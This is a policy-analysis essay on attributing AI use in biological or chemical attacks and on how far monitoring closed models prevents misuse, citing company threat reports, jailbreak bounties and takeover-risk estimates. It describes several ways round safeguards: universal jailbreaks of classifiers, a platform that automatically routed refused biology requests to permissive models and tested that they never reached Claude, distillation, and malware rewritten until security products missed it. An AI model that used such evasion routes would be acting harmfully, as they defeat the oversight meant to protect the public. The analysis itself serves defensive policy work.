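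When someone runs a model locally, investigators lose the chance of early warning that a provider's record offers. If the sender had asked a monitored chatbot for help that summer, the provider might have noticed before anyone fell ill. It might also have missed him, or banned him without telling the police, as OpenAI reportedly did with users who asked about poisons. An expert who needed little advice might have asked nothing suspicious.

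Other people can sometimes give a warning instead. A supplier may report a strange order, or a relative may call the police, and officers can then seize a computer before an attack. Indian authorities arrested the doctor they accused of planning to use a toxin before he carried out the alleged plan. But such warnings depend on somebody noticing something outside the computer, and a person who works alone, buys ordinary things and says little gives others few chances to do so.

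In the RAND interview about open-weight models, Steph Guerra treats early detection and later attribution as separate layers of defence. Real-time monitoring may catch misuse as it happens. The ability to respond quickly and attribute an attack is meant to deter people from attempting one. She thinks early detection and attribution might slow even a state with a weapons programme, which model safeguards alone would not do.

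Running an AI model locally hampers early detection much more than it weakens deterrence. Governments that fear retaliation and people who fear prison worry about being identified as the attacker, and investigators can identify them without learning which model they used. But investigators have to do so reasonably fast for the threat of punishment to be credible. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, they needed six years, even with a rare strain and a short list of laboratories.

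## What can be concluded about AI's part in an attack

Within days of a biological or chemical attack, investigators will probably ask the large AI companies to search their records, because they can do this before they have anyone's computer. The companies can look for a named person's accounts or, if investigators have no name, for conversations about the agent. If every company reports that it found nothing, that is far from enough to show that the attacker did not use AI, although politicians and journalists may draw that conclusion.

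### What an empty search is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much an empty search should change an investigator's mind:

chance of AI use after an empty search = p × (1 − r × f) ÷ (1 − p × r × f)

Here p is the chance, estimated before the search, that the attacker used AI, r is the share of AI-using attackers who leave a record that a provider can search, and f is the chance that the provider finds such a record. People who run a model locally leave no such record, and neither do most people who use a service with zero data retention or whose provider deleted the text months ago. The formula assumes that providers never mistake an innocent person's conversation for the attacker's.

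In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, the attackers used AI in 50. Thirty of those 50 attackers (60 per cent) left searchable records, and the companies find the records of 24 of them (80 per cent). The search finds nothing in the other 76 attacks, 26 of which involved AI. An empty search therefore lowers the chance that AI was used from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent (26 in 76).

If only 20 per cent of AI users leave records, 10 of the 50 attackers who used AI leave them, and the companies find 8. The search finds nothing in the other 92 attacks, and the attackers used AI in 42 of those. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance that an attacker used AI only from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent.

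| Chance of AI use before the search | After an empty search, if 60% of AI users leave records | After an empty search, if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 34% | 46% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% |

A more thorough search by the companies does not help much when few attackers leave records. If the companies could find every record that existed and still found nothing, the chance of AI use would be 44 per cent instead of 46. A search of the suspect's own computer could be far more informative. If it had a 70 per cent chance of revealing AI use that the companies had missed, and it also found nothing, the chance of AI use would fall from 46 per cent to about 20.

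An empty search makes AI use less likely, but if the attacker did use AI, it raises the chance that he left no searchable record, either because he ran a model locally or for some other reason. In the first example, 20 of the 50 AI users left no such record. After the search, 26 possible AI users remain, and those 20 make up 77 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent.

Nobody knows the value of r, and it probably differs between attackers. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. An ordinary chatbot fits that description, so many attackers may leave records with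 a provider. But a small altered model is also cheap, and someone who spends months on a biological weapon has more time to think about hiding than someone who plans a stabbing over a weekend.

The best evidence about an actual group concerns conventional weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used AI since 2023 to deploy captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and study failed attacks. The article describes the tools as "major frontier systems", which people usually reach through a provider, so the group probably left records. But the article's evidence comes from the interviews, not from provider records. If the providers had the records and did not recognise them, f may be low as well.

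### When a provider does find a record

If a company finds the attacker's account and it contains questions about the agent, this shows that he used AI, provided that the account was his and he typed the questions. But it shows contact with only one model. He may have used another on his own computer, and a cautious person would probably ask the most incriminating questions there, where nobody else could read them.

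A provider's log might contain forty general questions about laboratory work, one question about a toxin that the model refused to answer, and nothing after that. The attacker may have given up on AI at that point, or he may have asked a local model the next three hundred questions. In the second case, investigators who had only the provider's log might reasonably conclude that AI played a small part, even though most of its part was offline. They could also overestimate AI's part if the log was full of detailed answers that the attacker never used.

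A provider's record is therefore a good reason to look for the attacker's computer quickly, even if the record already seems to show what part AI played.

### Why uplift is harder to establish than use

One reliable trace is enough to show that an attacker used AI. To show uplift, investigators would have to compare what he did with what he would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

Randomised trials can compare groups that have AI with groups that don't. In one, RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack, and gave some of the teams a language model as well as the internet. After a real attack, investigators have no second group to compare with the attackers.

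Even a perfect trial would not settle an individual case. Suppose researchers had established that 5 in 100 people complete some difficult task without AI and 10 in 100 complete it with AI. Of the ten who succeed with AI, about five would have succeeded anyway, if AI never makes anyone fail. The general formula is:

share of AI users' successes that are due to AI = 1 − (success rate without AI ÷ success rate with AI)

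AI would have to more than double the success rate before anyone could say that a particular successful attacker probably owed his success to it. A criminal court would require much more certainty than "probably". Anthropic's factor of 2.53 can't be used as the increase in the success rate, because it compares scores for written plans rather than how many people succeed in making a weapon.

Past attacks are another possible comparison. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s involving ricin, a plant toxin. Most happened before chatbots existed. None of the plots or incidents caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude toxin of very low purity.

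If somebody uses a chatbot and makes the same crude toxin as earlier attackers, there is little reason to think the chatbot helped. If he kills many people, the cause could be AI, unusual skill or luck. The 40 earlier attempts all failed, but that does not prove that success requires AI. If every attempt had a 7 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 40 would fail. Many of the 40 were probably never serious attempts at mass killing, so there is even less evidence about how often serious attempts fail.

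### What a transcript adds

A full transcript allows a much better guess about what the attacker would have done without AI, though it can't settle the question. Specialists can identify the problem he was stuck on, check whether the model's answer was right, and see whether he later said it had worked. If the answer matches something distinctive about the finished weapon, he probably used it. Specialists can also look for the same answer with a search engine or in textbooks. If they find it within minutes, the model may have saved him only a few hours. The case for uplift is stronger if they need a week to work it out.

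A transcript still shows only what the model supplied. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, faced the same limit when it tested more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the group rated the models' answers to requests that a terrorist might make, but did not examine whether anyone could use those answers. An investigator, unlike the testers, can at least compare the advice with what the attacker later did.

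Without a transcript, investigators may know little more than that the attacker had a model. He could have used it to plan the whole project, to translate a single paper, or for something unrelated, such as writing cover letters. They can't tell whether the model refused him, or whether it gave him bad advice that delayed the attack by a month.

An attacker who survives and talks can supply some of the missing information. A former Boko Haram commander quoted in a Homeland Security News Wire article said that "AI gives you accuracy", in contrast to dangerous trial and error. He knew what the group had been able to do before it used AI, which no log would contain. But people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them, and a defendant may benefit from saying that a chatbot talked him into the attack.

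### Identifying a model from its text

Police may recover an AI answer without the program that produced it, for example on a printed page or in a message to a friend. The text alone is rarely enough to identify the model.

The most reliable method works only if the model's operator has watermarked the text by hiding a pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next fragments of text into two equal groups at every step, and the software slightly favours one group. Someone with the key can then count how many fragments come from the favoured group. In 200 fragments of unmarked text, about 100 will. If 140 do, the text is almost certainly watermarked, because the odds of that happening by chance are below one in 10 million. If police have only 20 fragments, the same proportion, 14 from the favoured group, would occur by chance about 6 per cent of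 the time.

Tse and colleagues point out that a company serving a closed model can mark its output, but that anyone can run an open-weight model without such marks. Even if the developer has built a marking method into the weights, users can strip it out. According to the framework, this complicates attribution after an incident.

Investigators can also compare writing style. Models tend to reuse certain phrases and ways of arranging an answer, and software can learn to tell some models apart by these habits. But software trained to recognise 20 models may attribute a text to one of those 20 even if a different model wrote it. Style also changes with the user's instructions, translation and editing. Some developers train models on other models' answers, which makes their styles more alike.

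If police have a list of suspected open-weight models, they can run each one and calculate how likely it was to produce the text. Suppose one model makes each fragment of the text 5 per cent more likely than another does. Over 200 fragments, the first model would be 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as likely to produce the whole text. That would be strong evidence for the first model over the second, though an untested third model might fit better still.

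This calculation works best when police also have the question, because a model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. It is much worse at distinguishing an altered model from its original. If the two models' probabilities differ by only half a per cent per fragment, the ratio over 200 fragments is less than three. Police might be fairly sure which family of models the text came from and still not know whether the attacker used the official version or an altered one.

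The content of a recovered answer may help a little in identifying the model. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing dangerous requests, and an altered version scored about 3. An answer that the original would normally refuse to give therefore points towards the altered version, but the attacker may have tricked the original into answering. Heavier alteration can also hide the model's family. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, relaying a WIRED report, describes a neo-Nazi who used an altered model to train his own extremist chatbot and sold access to it. After that much retraining, the chatbot may no longer write like the model it came from.

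Investigators also have many altered models to consider. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Belfer Center's paper, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 listings. Even allowing for duplicates, no laboratory is likely to have tested them all. Dates also do little to rule models out, because altered versions of a new model now appear in less than three days on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024, according to ENTER.CO.

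Casper and colleagues describe tracing where open-weight models come from and how people use them as one of the field's unsolved technical problems. For now, text analysis is more useful for checking a model police have already found on a suspect's disk than for finding out which model to look for.

### Has anyone tied an attack to a local model?

Investigators do not appear to have tied any publicly known biological or chemical attack to a locally run model. This conclusion is provisional, because a case mentioned only in a local newspaper or a court file could have escaped notice.

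Casper told Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that there had been no major biological or chemical incidents so far. He also said that people in a case in India had consulted models about making substances such as ricin. The case appears in the interview as the "Red Four attack". He may have meant the ricin plot that Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad uncovered in November 2025, but GNET reports that the authorities disrupted that plot. It also seems to be the case in which officials recovered a doctor's ChatGPT history, and ChatGPT is a closed service.

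Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real cases in which AI gave practical help with an attack or a plot. ENTER.CO reports that the list has more than 30 entries, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. It does not report how many of the cases involved local models, or whether any involved biological or chemical agents. A death on the list also does not mean that the victim would have lived if the attacker had not used AI.

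CBS News, however, reports that the same organisation found no evidence of terrorists using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This second statement seems most likely to refer only to altered models. If so, the two statements are compatible, and almost all the known operational use involved other models. That could be because terrorists seldom use altered models, or because nobody notices when they do.

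The security company Alice describes the case that comes closest to involving a weapon. It says NPR reported on a member of an extremist forum who used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a well-known tower. Alice sells safety testing for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. It also does not say whether the man ran the model on his own computer.

This lack of cases is good evidence that no local model has yet helped anyone carry out a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack, because the attack itself would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about small poisonings, which doctors may mistake for illness, and about failed or abandoned projects. Someone who tried to make a toxin with a local model's advice and gave up would not be in any list of cases.

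### The Belfer Center's forecasts

The Belfer Center's paper, published on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical. It outlines two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions about how such an attack may occur, worded so that later events could prove them wrong. Neither the scenarios nor the predictions are findings about an attack that has happened.

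In the interview, Casper said he thinks a major attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. He sees credible risks within months, or a year or two, "if not now", but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks because researchers publish less about them. He expects an open-weight model to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

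Casper's forecast about which models attackers will use is broad. Only an attack that used a closed model with good safeguards would contradict it. The forecast is still useful because many of the most capable models are closed and have good safeguards, and Casper predicts that attackers will not use them.

Claims about which models attackers use can be checked only if somebody finds out which model was used in each attack. Suppose that attackers use hosted and local models equally often, but investigators discover 80 per cent of the hosted use and only 20 per cent of the local use. Four out of five of the attacks they recognise as AI-enabled will then involve hosted models, and the first one they recognise probably will too. Open-weight models would therefore look safer than they are. Commentators could also make the opposite error, by treating every search of providers' records that finds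 nothing as a sign that the attacker used a local model.

The threshold for a major attack also excludes small attacks, so it would not count a case in which a man poisoned his family with a local model's help.

### Blame, wrong conclusions and lost lessons

If an attacker used one model that kept records and another that did not, the public will hear about the first. Because records of the conversations existed, Florida's attorney general was able to allege that ChatGPT gave the Florida State suspect significant advice. A prosecutor could hardly make the same case against the developer of an offline model whose answers nobody had saved. The company with the logs could easily get all of the blame, even if it deserves only some.

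That gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. A provider that deletes conversations immediately has nothing embarrassing to hand over after an attack, but it also loses any evidence that its model refused, which in some cases would be its best defence.

Investigators may officially report that they found no evidence of AI use, and within a year people may remember them saying that the attacker did not use AI. In the example with few records, there is still a 46 per cent chance that he did. People could be just as quick to make the opposite mistake if police announce that they found a downloaded model on the suspect's computer. Many will assume that he used it to learn how to make the weapon, even if he had installed it for something unrelated, such as his tax return.

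A wrong conclusion about which kind of model an attacker used could shape legislation. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including compulsory data collection and limits on the distribution of models. Limits on distribution would not have stopped an attacker who used an ordinary chatbot, and providers could not have collected data on one who worked offline. A government that guesses wrong about the model may therefore restrict a great deal of legitimate work without addressing the method the next attacker will use.

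Developers would also lose information that they need. The Belfer Center paper was meant partly to leave people better informed after a first attack, so that they could prevent a second or third. When someone misuses a closed model, its provider can read the conversation, find out which safeguard failed, and fix it. When an attacker uses a local model, the right response depends on facts that may exist only on the attacker's disk. If the model was an official version that refused nothing, its developer could train the next one to refuse. If it had been altered, refusal training would not have stopped the attacker, and the developer would do better to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the next model's training data. If the disk is gone, the developer won't know which fix is needed or even that its model was used.

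## Whether monitoring closed models reduces misuse

A provider can fix a safeguard once it learns that the safeguard failed, but the fix protects people only if would-be attackers keep using the provider's service. Anyone the provider refuses or bans can look for an open-weight model instead. The effect of monitoring on misuse therefore depends largely on what these people do next, which providers seldom see.

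### What companies claim for monitoring

AI companies claim that monitoring blocks dangerous help, deters or delays attackers, and gives society early warning. A company can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. For example, a provider could block every dangerous request without warning anyone, or miss a request and still alert the police a week later.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* makes the most specific claim, which is that its classifiers "block the model from producing information" that someone would need for a chemical or biological attack. On hacking, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had "no evidence" that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic described the theft of data from roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. OpenAI's finding is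 therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do, though the two accounts don't contradict each other, because they cover different models and were written almost a year apart.

Developers seldom say so directly that monitoring deters misuse. Anthropic comes closest when it notes that an attacker who buys a way around its classifiers on the black market would run an "additional risk of detection". It also expects its safeguards to slow people down, because it thinks someone whose method works only briefly would "struggle to get useful guidance across an extended project".

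Anthropic argues in its September report that providers can give early warning because they see activity that governments can't. Outsiders have usually discovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, often after somebody had built something, while a provider may see the design work. The company says this gives society "a window of opportunity" for advocacy, new policy and, in extreme cases, police action. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI similarly says it publishes cases to help other companies and the public recognise such threats.

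In February, however, Anthropic had given a possible lack of early warning signs as one reason for prioritising chemical and biological attacks. Both statements could be true, since a company may notice a laboratory's research programme over months of ordinary use and still miss one person who asks a few careful questions.

### What a block prevents if people can switch

A simple model shows how much displacement matters to the first claim. It covers people who start on a closed service and intend to do harm:

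share of harm prevented = b × (1 − s × r)

Here b is the share of these people whom the service blocks, s is the share of blocked people who switch to an open-weight model, and r is how useful that model is to them compared with the closed one. "Harm" means only the harm that AI help adds, so it excludes damage that people would do without any model.

Suppose 100 people would each cause one unit of harm with the closed model's help. The service blocks 80 of them, and the other 20 cause 20 units. Of the 80 who are blocked, 40 give up and 40 switch to an open-weight model that is 70 per cent as useful, with which they cause 28 units. The total is 48 units instead of 100, so monitoring has prevented 52 per cent of the harm.

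If 90 per cent of the 80 blocked people switch to the open-weight model, and it is 95 per cent as useful, those 72 people cause about 68 units. Adding the 20 units from the people the service never blocked brings the total to about 88, so monitoring has prevented only 12 per cent.

All these inputs are invented. The evidence that bears on each is uneven:

| Input | First example | Second example | Evidence that bears on it |
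|---|---|---|---|
| b, share blocked | 0.8 | 0.8 | Attempts to defeat classifiers, and cases in which they let requests through |
| s, share of blocked people who switch | 0.5 | 0.9 | What users did after refusals and bans, when a provider could still see them |
| r, relative usefulness of the open-weight model | 0.7 | 0.95 | Comparisons of stronger and weaker models, and estimates of the capability lag |
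| Harm prevented | 52% | 12% | |

A company can increase b by building better classifiers, but how much harm this prevents depends on the other two inputs. A perfect classifier would raise the harm prevented from 52 to 65 per cent in the first example, but only from 12 to about 15 per cent in the second, where switching is easy and the substitute is good.

### How much the classifiers block

Anthropic tests its classifiers by paying people to defeat them. It offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different dangerous questions. According to Anthropic, an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. As of February 2026, the company knew of no universal jailbreak against these classifiers that an ordinary internet search would find.

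Anthropic's contractors had found no such methods in private criminal markets either, though the company admits they may not have reached the places where people trade them. Participants in the paid tests and other outside testers did find some. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of these, more slowly than it had hoped. Most of the methods also seemed to make the model's answers worse.

Anthropic had earlier predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could still give an attacker 6 to 12 days of access. An attacker planning on paper could save up dozens of questions for those days. This is harder for someone whose next question depends on how yesterday's experiment failed, so the classifiers may hinder laboratory work more than planning.

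Safeguards on closed models can also fail to block requests, as cases in Anthropic's September report show. The classifiers let through the specialists' work on toxins. Anthropic says its safeguards stopped many of the Yemeni rocket-builders' requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

Only one of the September cases, a campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may show that the stronger safeguards on those models work. It may also reflect limited access, since Anthropic never opened some of the Mythos models to the general public.

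Someone blocked by one company can also try another closed service, and SecureBio's tests found that models differ widely in how often they refuse. Anthropic rates its contribution to the risk of a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It believes the same rating would apply to the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Developers of open-weight models can't meet that condition, because downloaded copies run without classifiers.

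Anthropic's list of ways an attacker might get help covers jailbreaks, stolen credentials and stolen weights. One item is redacted, and the published items do not include switching to an open-weight model. This is reasonable in an assessment of Anthropic's own models, but it means the low rating is no evidence about s, the share of blocked people who switch.

### Who switches, and who gives up

Many people who ask a chatbot for dangerous help are probably unskilled and use whichever service they already have. Someone who types out a plan to poison his neighbour while logged in under his own name has not thought much about who can read it, and is unlikely to have a local model as a backup.

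To switch to an open-weight model, a user banned from a closed one would have to know that such models exist, choose one that answers harmful questions, and find a computer that can run it. He would also have to judge whether its advice was any good. A ban may be enough to make someone acting on impulse give up.

However, switching to open-weight models has become much easier. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open-weight models, cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. People can now download models that someone else has already altered, so a user may only need to find one.

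An intermediary can even switch users to another model without any action on their part. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers automatically sent refused biology requests to more permissive models. Its developers wrote a test using prompts that Claude normally refuses, and Anthropic says the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Every refusal could help the developers decide which requests to send elsewhere. The scientists didn't need to know anything about open-weight models, or even that Claude would have refused their requests.

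The people most likely to switch may also be the most dangerous. Suppose nine in ten misusers are casual, one in ten is determined, and the service blocks 80 per cent of each group. Only 20 per cent of the blocked casual users switch, to a substitute that is 70 per cent as useful. By the formula, monitoring prevents 69 per cent of the harm casual users would have done. The determined users behave as in the second example, so monitoring prevents 12 per cent of the harm they would have done.

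In this case, nearly three-quarters of blocked users give up. But if the determined users account for half of the potential harm, monitoring prevents only 40 per cent of the total. If they account for nine-tenths, it prevents 17 per cent. A company could therefore be right that its safeguards deter most misusers, even if they prevent little of the harm.

### How good the substitute is

Anthropic's planning trial gives a rough idea of r. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, against 42 per cent with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Opus 4. Sonnet 4 added 17 points and Opus 4 added 38, so the weaker model gave about 45 per cent of the stronger one's benefit.

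If r were 0.45, monitoring would prevent about 48 per cent of the harm even if 90 per cent of blocked people switched. But the trial is weak evidence for any exact figure. Both models were closed, and the gap between them may be larger or smaller than the gap between today's best closed and open-weight models. The scores also have margins of error of 11 and 13 points, and at the extremes the weaker model could have given anywhere from about an eighth of the benefit to all of it.

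Some people go to considerable trouble to use closed models, which suggests that they don't consider open-weight models as good. In the September report, criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned to Claude within days of a ban, although it already had other models. But these users may simply have liked Claude for programming and ordinary research. The platform used a substitute model for the biology requests that Claude refused.

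For some kinds of misuse, even a poor substitute for a closed model would be good enough. OpenAI describes a Russian-linked operation that used ChatGPT to write seven social media posts from one prompt. Different accounts published six of them. One was viewed more than 150,000 times and another 57 times, and OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the accounts' follower counts. An operation with popular accounts would lose little by using a model that writes slightly worse. A small difference in accuracy could matter much more in a biological project.

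Users of closed models can also improve the substitutes. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of training models on Claude's answers without permission, a practice called distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says the company used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, which include open-weight versions. A model trained this way does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic's research found that it can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

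A provider that looked only for dangerous questions would miss this copying. Even if it refused every request about pathogens, its answers to other questions could help train a model that does answer such requests, because general reasoning ability is also useful in biology. If Anthropic's accusations are roughly right, the capability lag depends partly on how well companies can stop others from copying their models.

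### What a few months of delay can achieve

Epoch AI estimates the capability lag at about four months. If a company bans someone in March who needs the ability of its best model, he may be able to run something comparable by July. The best closed model will have improved by then, but that doesn't matter if the older ability is enough for his attack. For someone who can wait, r therefore rises towards 1.

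Waiting may not delay him by the full four months either, because he can use the time to buy equipment, practise or read. But a four-month wait could be enough to stop someone who wants to act this week or whose motive may fade.

How much defenders can do in four months varies by subject. A software company can often fix a known flaw within days or weeks, so a delay may let it protect many of its customers before attackers can exploit the flaw. But even software defences may not last. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

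Defence is much slower in biology. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warns that capable models might help people quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take several years "in the best case". Its example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. If that is right, a four-month delay is too short to prepare a full defence against a new pathogen, though it may be enough to buy protective equipment or finish work already under way.

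In the same statement, Anthropic disputes the claim, made by technology companies in an open letter, that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It thinks the opposite is at least as likely and says that testing should settle the question. Its warning also weakens the case for its own monitoring, because the slower the defence, the less a delay of a few months can achieve.

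### Where users went after a refusal

In October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including fake complaints from foreign residents and attacks on her over the cost of living. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

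OpenAI concludes that the operation went ahead without ChatGPT. Its investigators found memes and a hashtag online that matched the user's report, and none of it appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The campaign attracted very little attention. The memes they found had at most 108 views each, and the videos had fewer than ten. ChatGPT's refusal may not explain this failure, because according to the user's report, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

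The user's other reports showed that the wider programme ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. OpenAI does not say which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in planning the campaign against Takaichi, and the planners may have written the rest themselves. Either way, the refusal delayed them by no more than about two weeks.

The account was much more valuable as a source of warning. It revealed a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that targeted critics of the Chinese government in many countries. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, said the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

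Users in Anthropic's September report also carried on after a refusal or ban, and Anthropic could still see some of what they did:

| User | What the company withheld | What the user did next | How the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner of the campaign against Takaichi | A campaign plan | Went ahead without ChatGPT | The user returned for help with a report |
| Chikungunya platform | Answers to sensitive biology requests | Sent those requests to more permissive models | The developers used Claude to write the code |
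| Avian influenza researcher | Help from stronger models | Continued with weaker Claude models | The messages were in Anthropic's records |
| Alibaba | Access through a large group of fraudulent accounts | Moved to a second group of accounts | The second group also used Claude |

The influenza case is the best evidence that blocking can reduce uplift, because the researcher kept working but got only limited, mainly clerical help. The other cases are better evidence that monitoring can give early warning, since the users found another way to continue and the company learned about it.

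In all four cases the displacement stayed visible because the user still wanted something from the same company, much of it routine help such as editing or programming. A good local model can already edit a report, and once users do that work locally too, they leave no trace with the provider. Published threat reports may encourage this by describing the habits that gave earlier users away.

A provider may therefore have to choose between blocking a suspicious user and monitoring him for early warning. An immediate ban stops the provider's model from helping him, but the provider may lose track of what he does. If it lets him continue, it may learn more about his plans and accomplices, but its model could give him useful help in the meantime.

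Telling the police can reduce this conflict, because they may be able to stop someone whichever model he uses next. If they stop a share d of the people whom the provider blocks, the formula becomes:

share of harm prevented = b × (1 − (1 − d) × s × r)

If the police stop one in five, the harm prevented rises from 52 to 58 per cent in the first example, and from 12 to 25 per cent in the second, where almost everybody switches. One in five is also an invented figure and may be far too high, since OpenAI reportedly didn't tell the authorities about any of the users it banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons.

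Deterrence is the hardest of the three claims to test against these cases. Someone frightened by monitoring leaves no record if he gives up before asking anything or uses a local model instead. The provider could at most notice that an account has gone quiet, and the user may have lost interest or opened another account under a different name. The people who disguised their location to reach Claude clearly knew that somebody might be watching, but they became more careful and did not stop.

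### Why published cases can mislead

Almost all the detailed evidence about AI misuse comes from companies that monitor their own services, so published cases give a distorted picture of which models people misuse. Suppose 100 people misuse AI in a year, 40 through monitored services and 60 with models they run locally. The providers catch half of the 40, and nobody notices the other 60. The public learns of 20 cases, all involving monitored services, although 60 per cent of the misuse involved local models.

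A fall in known cases can also mislead. Suppose 20 of the 40 people using closed models move to local ones the following year, perhaps because they have read about the bans. Providers catch half of the remaining 20, so the number of known cases falls from 20 to 10. A company could present this as proof that its safeguards work, but the same 100 people are still misusing AI, and 80 of them now do so where no provider can see them.

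Known cases can also rise without any increase in misuse. If nobody moves but the providers get better at detection and catch 30 of the 40, known cases rise by half, and a newspaper might mistakenly report a surge in AI misuse.

Careless users are also easier to catch than careful ones, and companies choose which cases to publish. A remarkable case makes a better report than a routine request for a phishing e-mail. These reports therefore show what some misusers do, but not how common each kind of misuse is.

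This makes s, the share of blocked people who switch, especially hard to estimate from published cases. The known examples of displacement come from people who never fully left the service. They don't include people who gave up or people who moved entirely to local models, and a provider can't tell those two groups apart. Police could examine the computers of people banned by providers to find out how many later installed a local model, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

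### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost of open release

Monitoring would be worth much more if blocked users had no other model to use. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the value of such a situation by comparing two scenarios. In one, developers release open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In the other, nobody releases such models, and closed models with the same ability have good safeguards.

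Greenblatt expects the releases to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average, though he is very uncertain about the figure. In most years there would be no such deaths. The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks these models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from a larger increase or from other attacks, including deadlier pandemics.

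His estimate also implies that delaying open release at this level of ability by four months would mean about 33,000 fewer deaths on average, if closed models had good safeguards in the meantime. This is a large benefit even though it happens only once, and it doesn't depend on anybody developing a vaccine in those four months.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the deaths. He worries most that people will lose control of much more powerful AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects AI to kill, on average, perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, through takeover or in other ways. He thinks releasing open-weight models would reduce this larger risk by making the public more aware of AI and by letting outside researchers study and change the models in ways that closed services don't allow.

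His conclusion follows from the size of these numbers. Twenty per cent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so if open release cut that expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would save about 100,000 lives, enough to offset the deaths he expects from biological attacks in a year. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or that open-weight models make it more likely, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of biological risk.

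Readers questioned both sides of the calculation. One calculated that epidemics since 1900 killed the equivalent, at today's population, of about 2.4 million people a year on average, so Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4 per cent, but the reader didn't know whether that was too low or too high. Greenblatt replied that there were more formal estimates based on expert surveys, but he believed they were not yet public.

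Another reader argued that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by releasing only small models, which are less dangerous. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but thought researchers did use some fairly large models and would use bigger ones in future. A third objection was that terrorists rarely seem to choose the methods that would kill the most people. Greenblatt answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the small probabilities in his estimate.

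In June 2025, Greenblatt advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against the open release of models that could help amateurs, and he did not campaign for it himself. His view is different for more capable models. He thinks open release would probably be harmful once models could speed up AI research progress by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He also expects the biological risk to be much higher once models can significantly accelerate research on new weapons. He would see less benefit in releasing open-weight models if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed ones.

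His estimate of 100,000 deaths assumes that nobody has released an open-weight model with the dangerous ability, so it can't be used as the number of lives that monitoring saves today. Once somebody releases one, the people a company refuses can use it instead, even if the company keeps its next model closed and guards it well.

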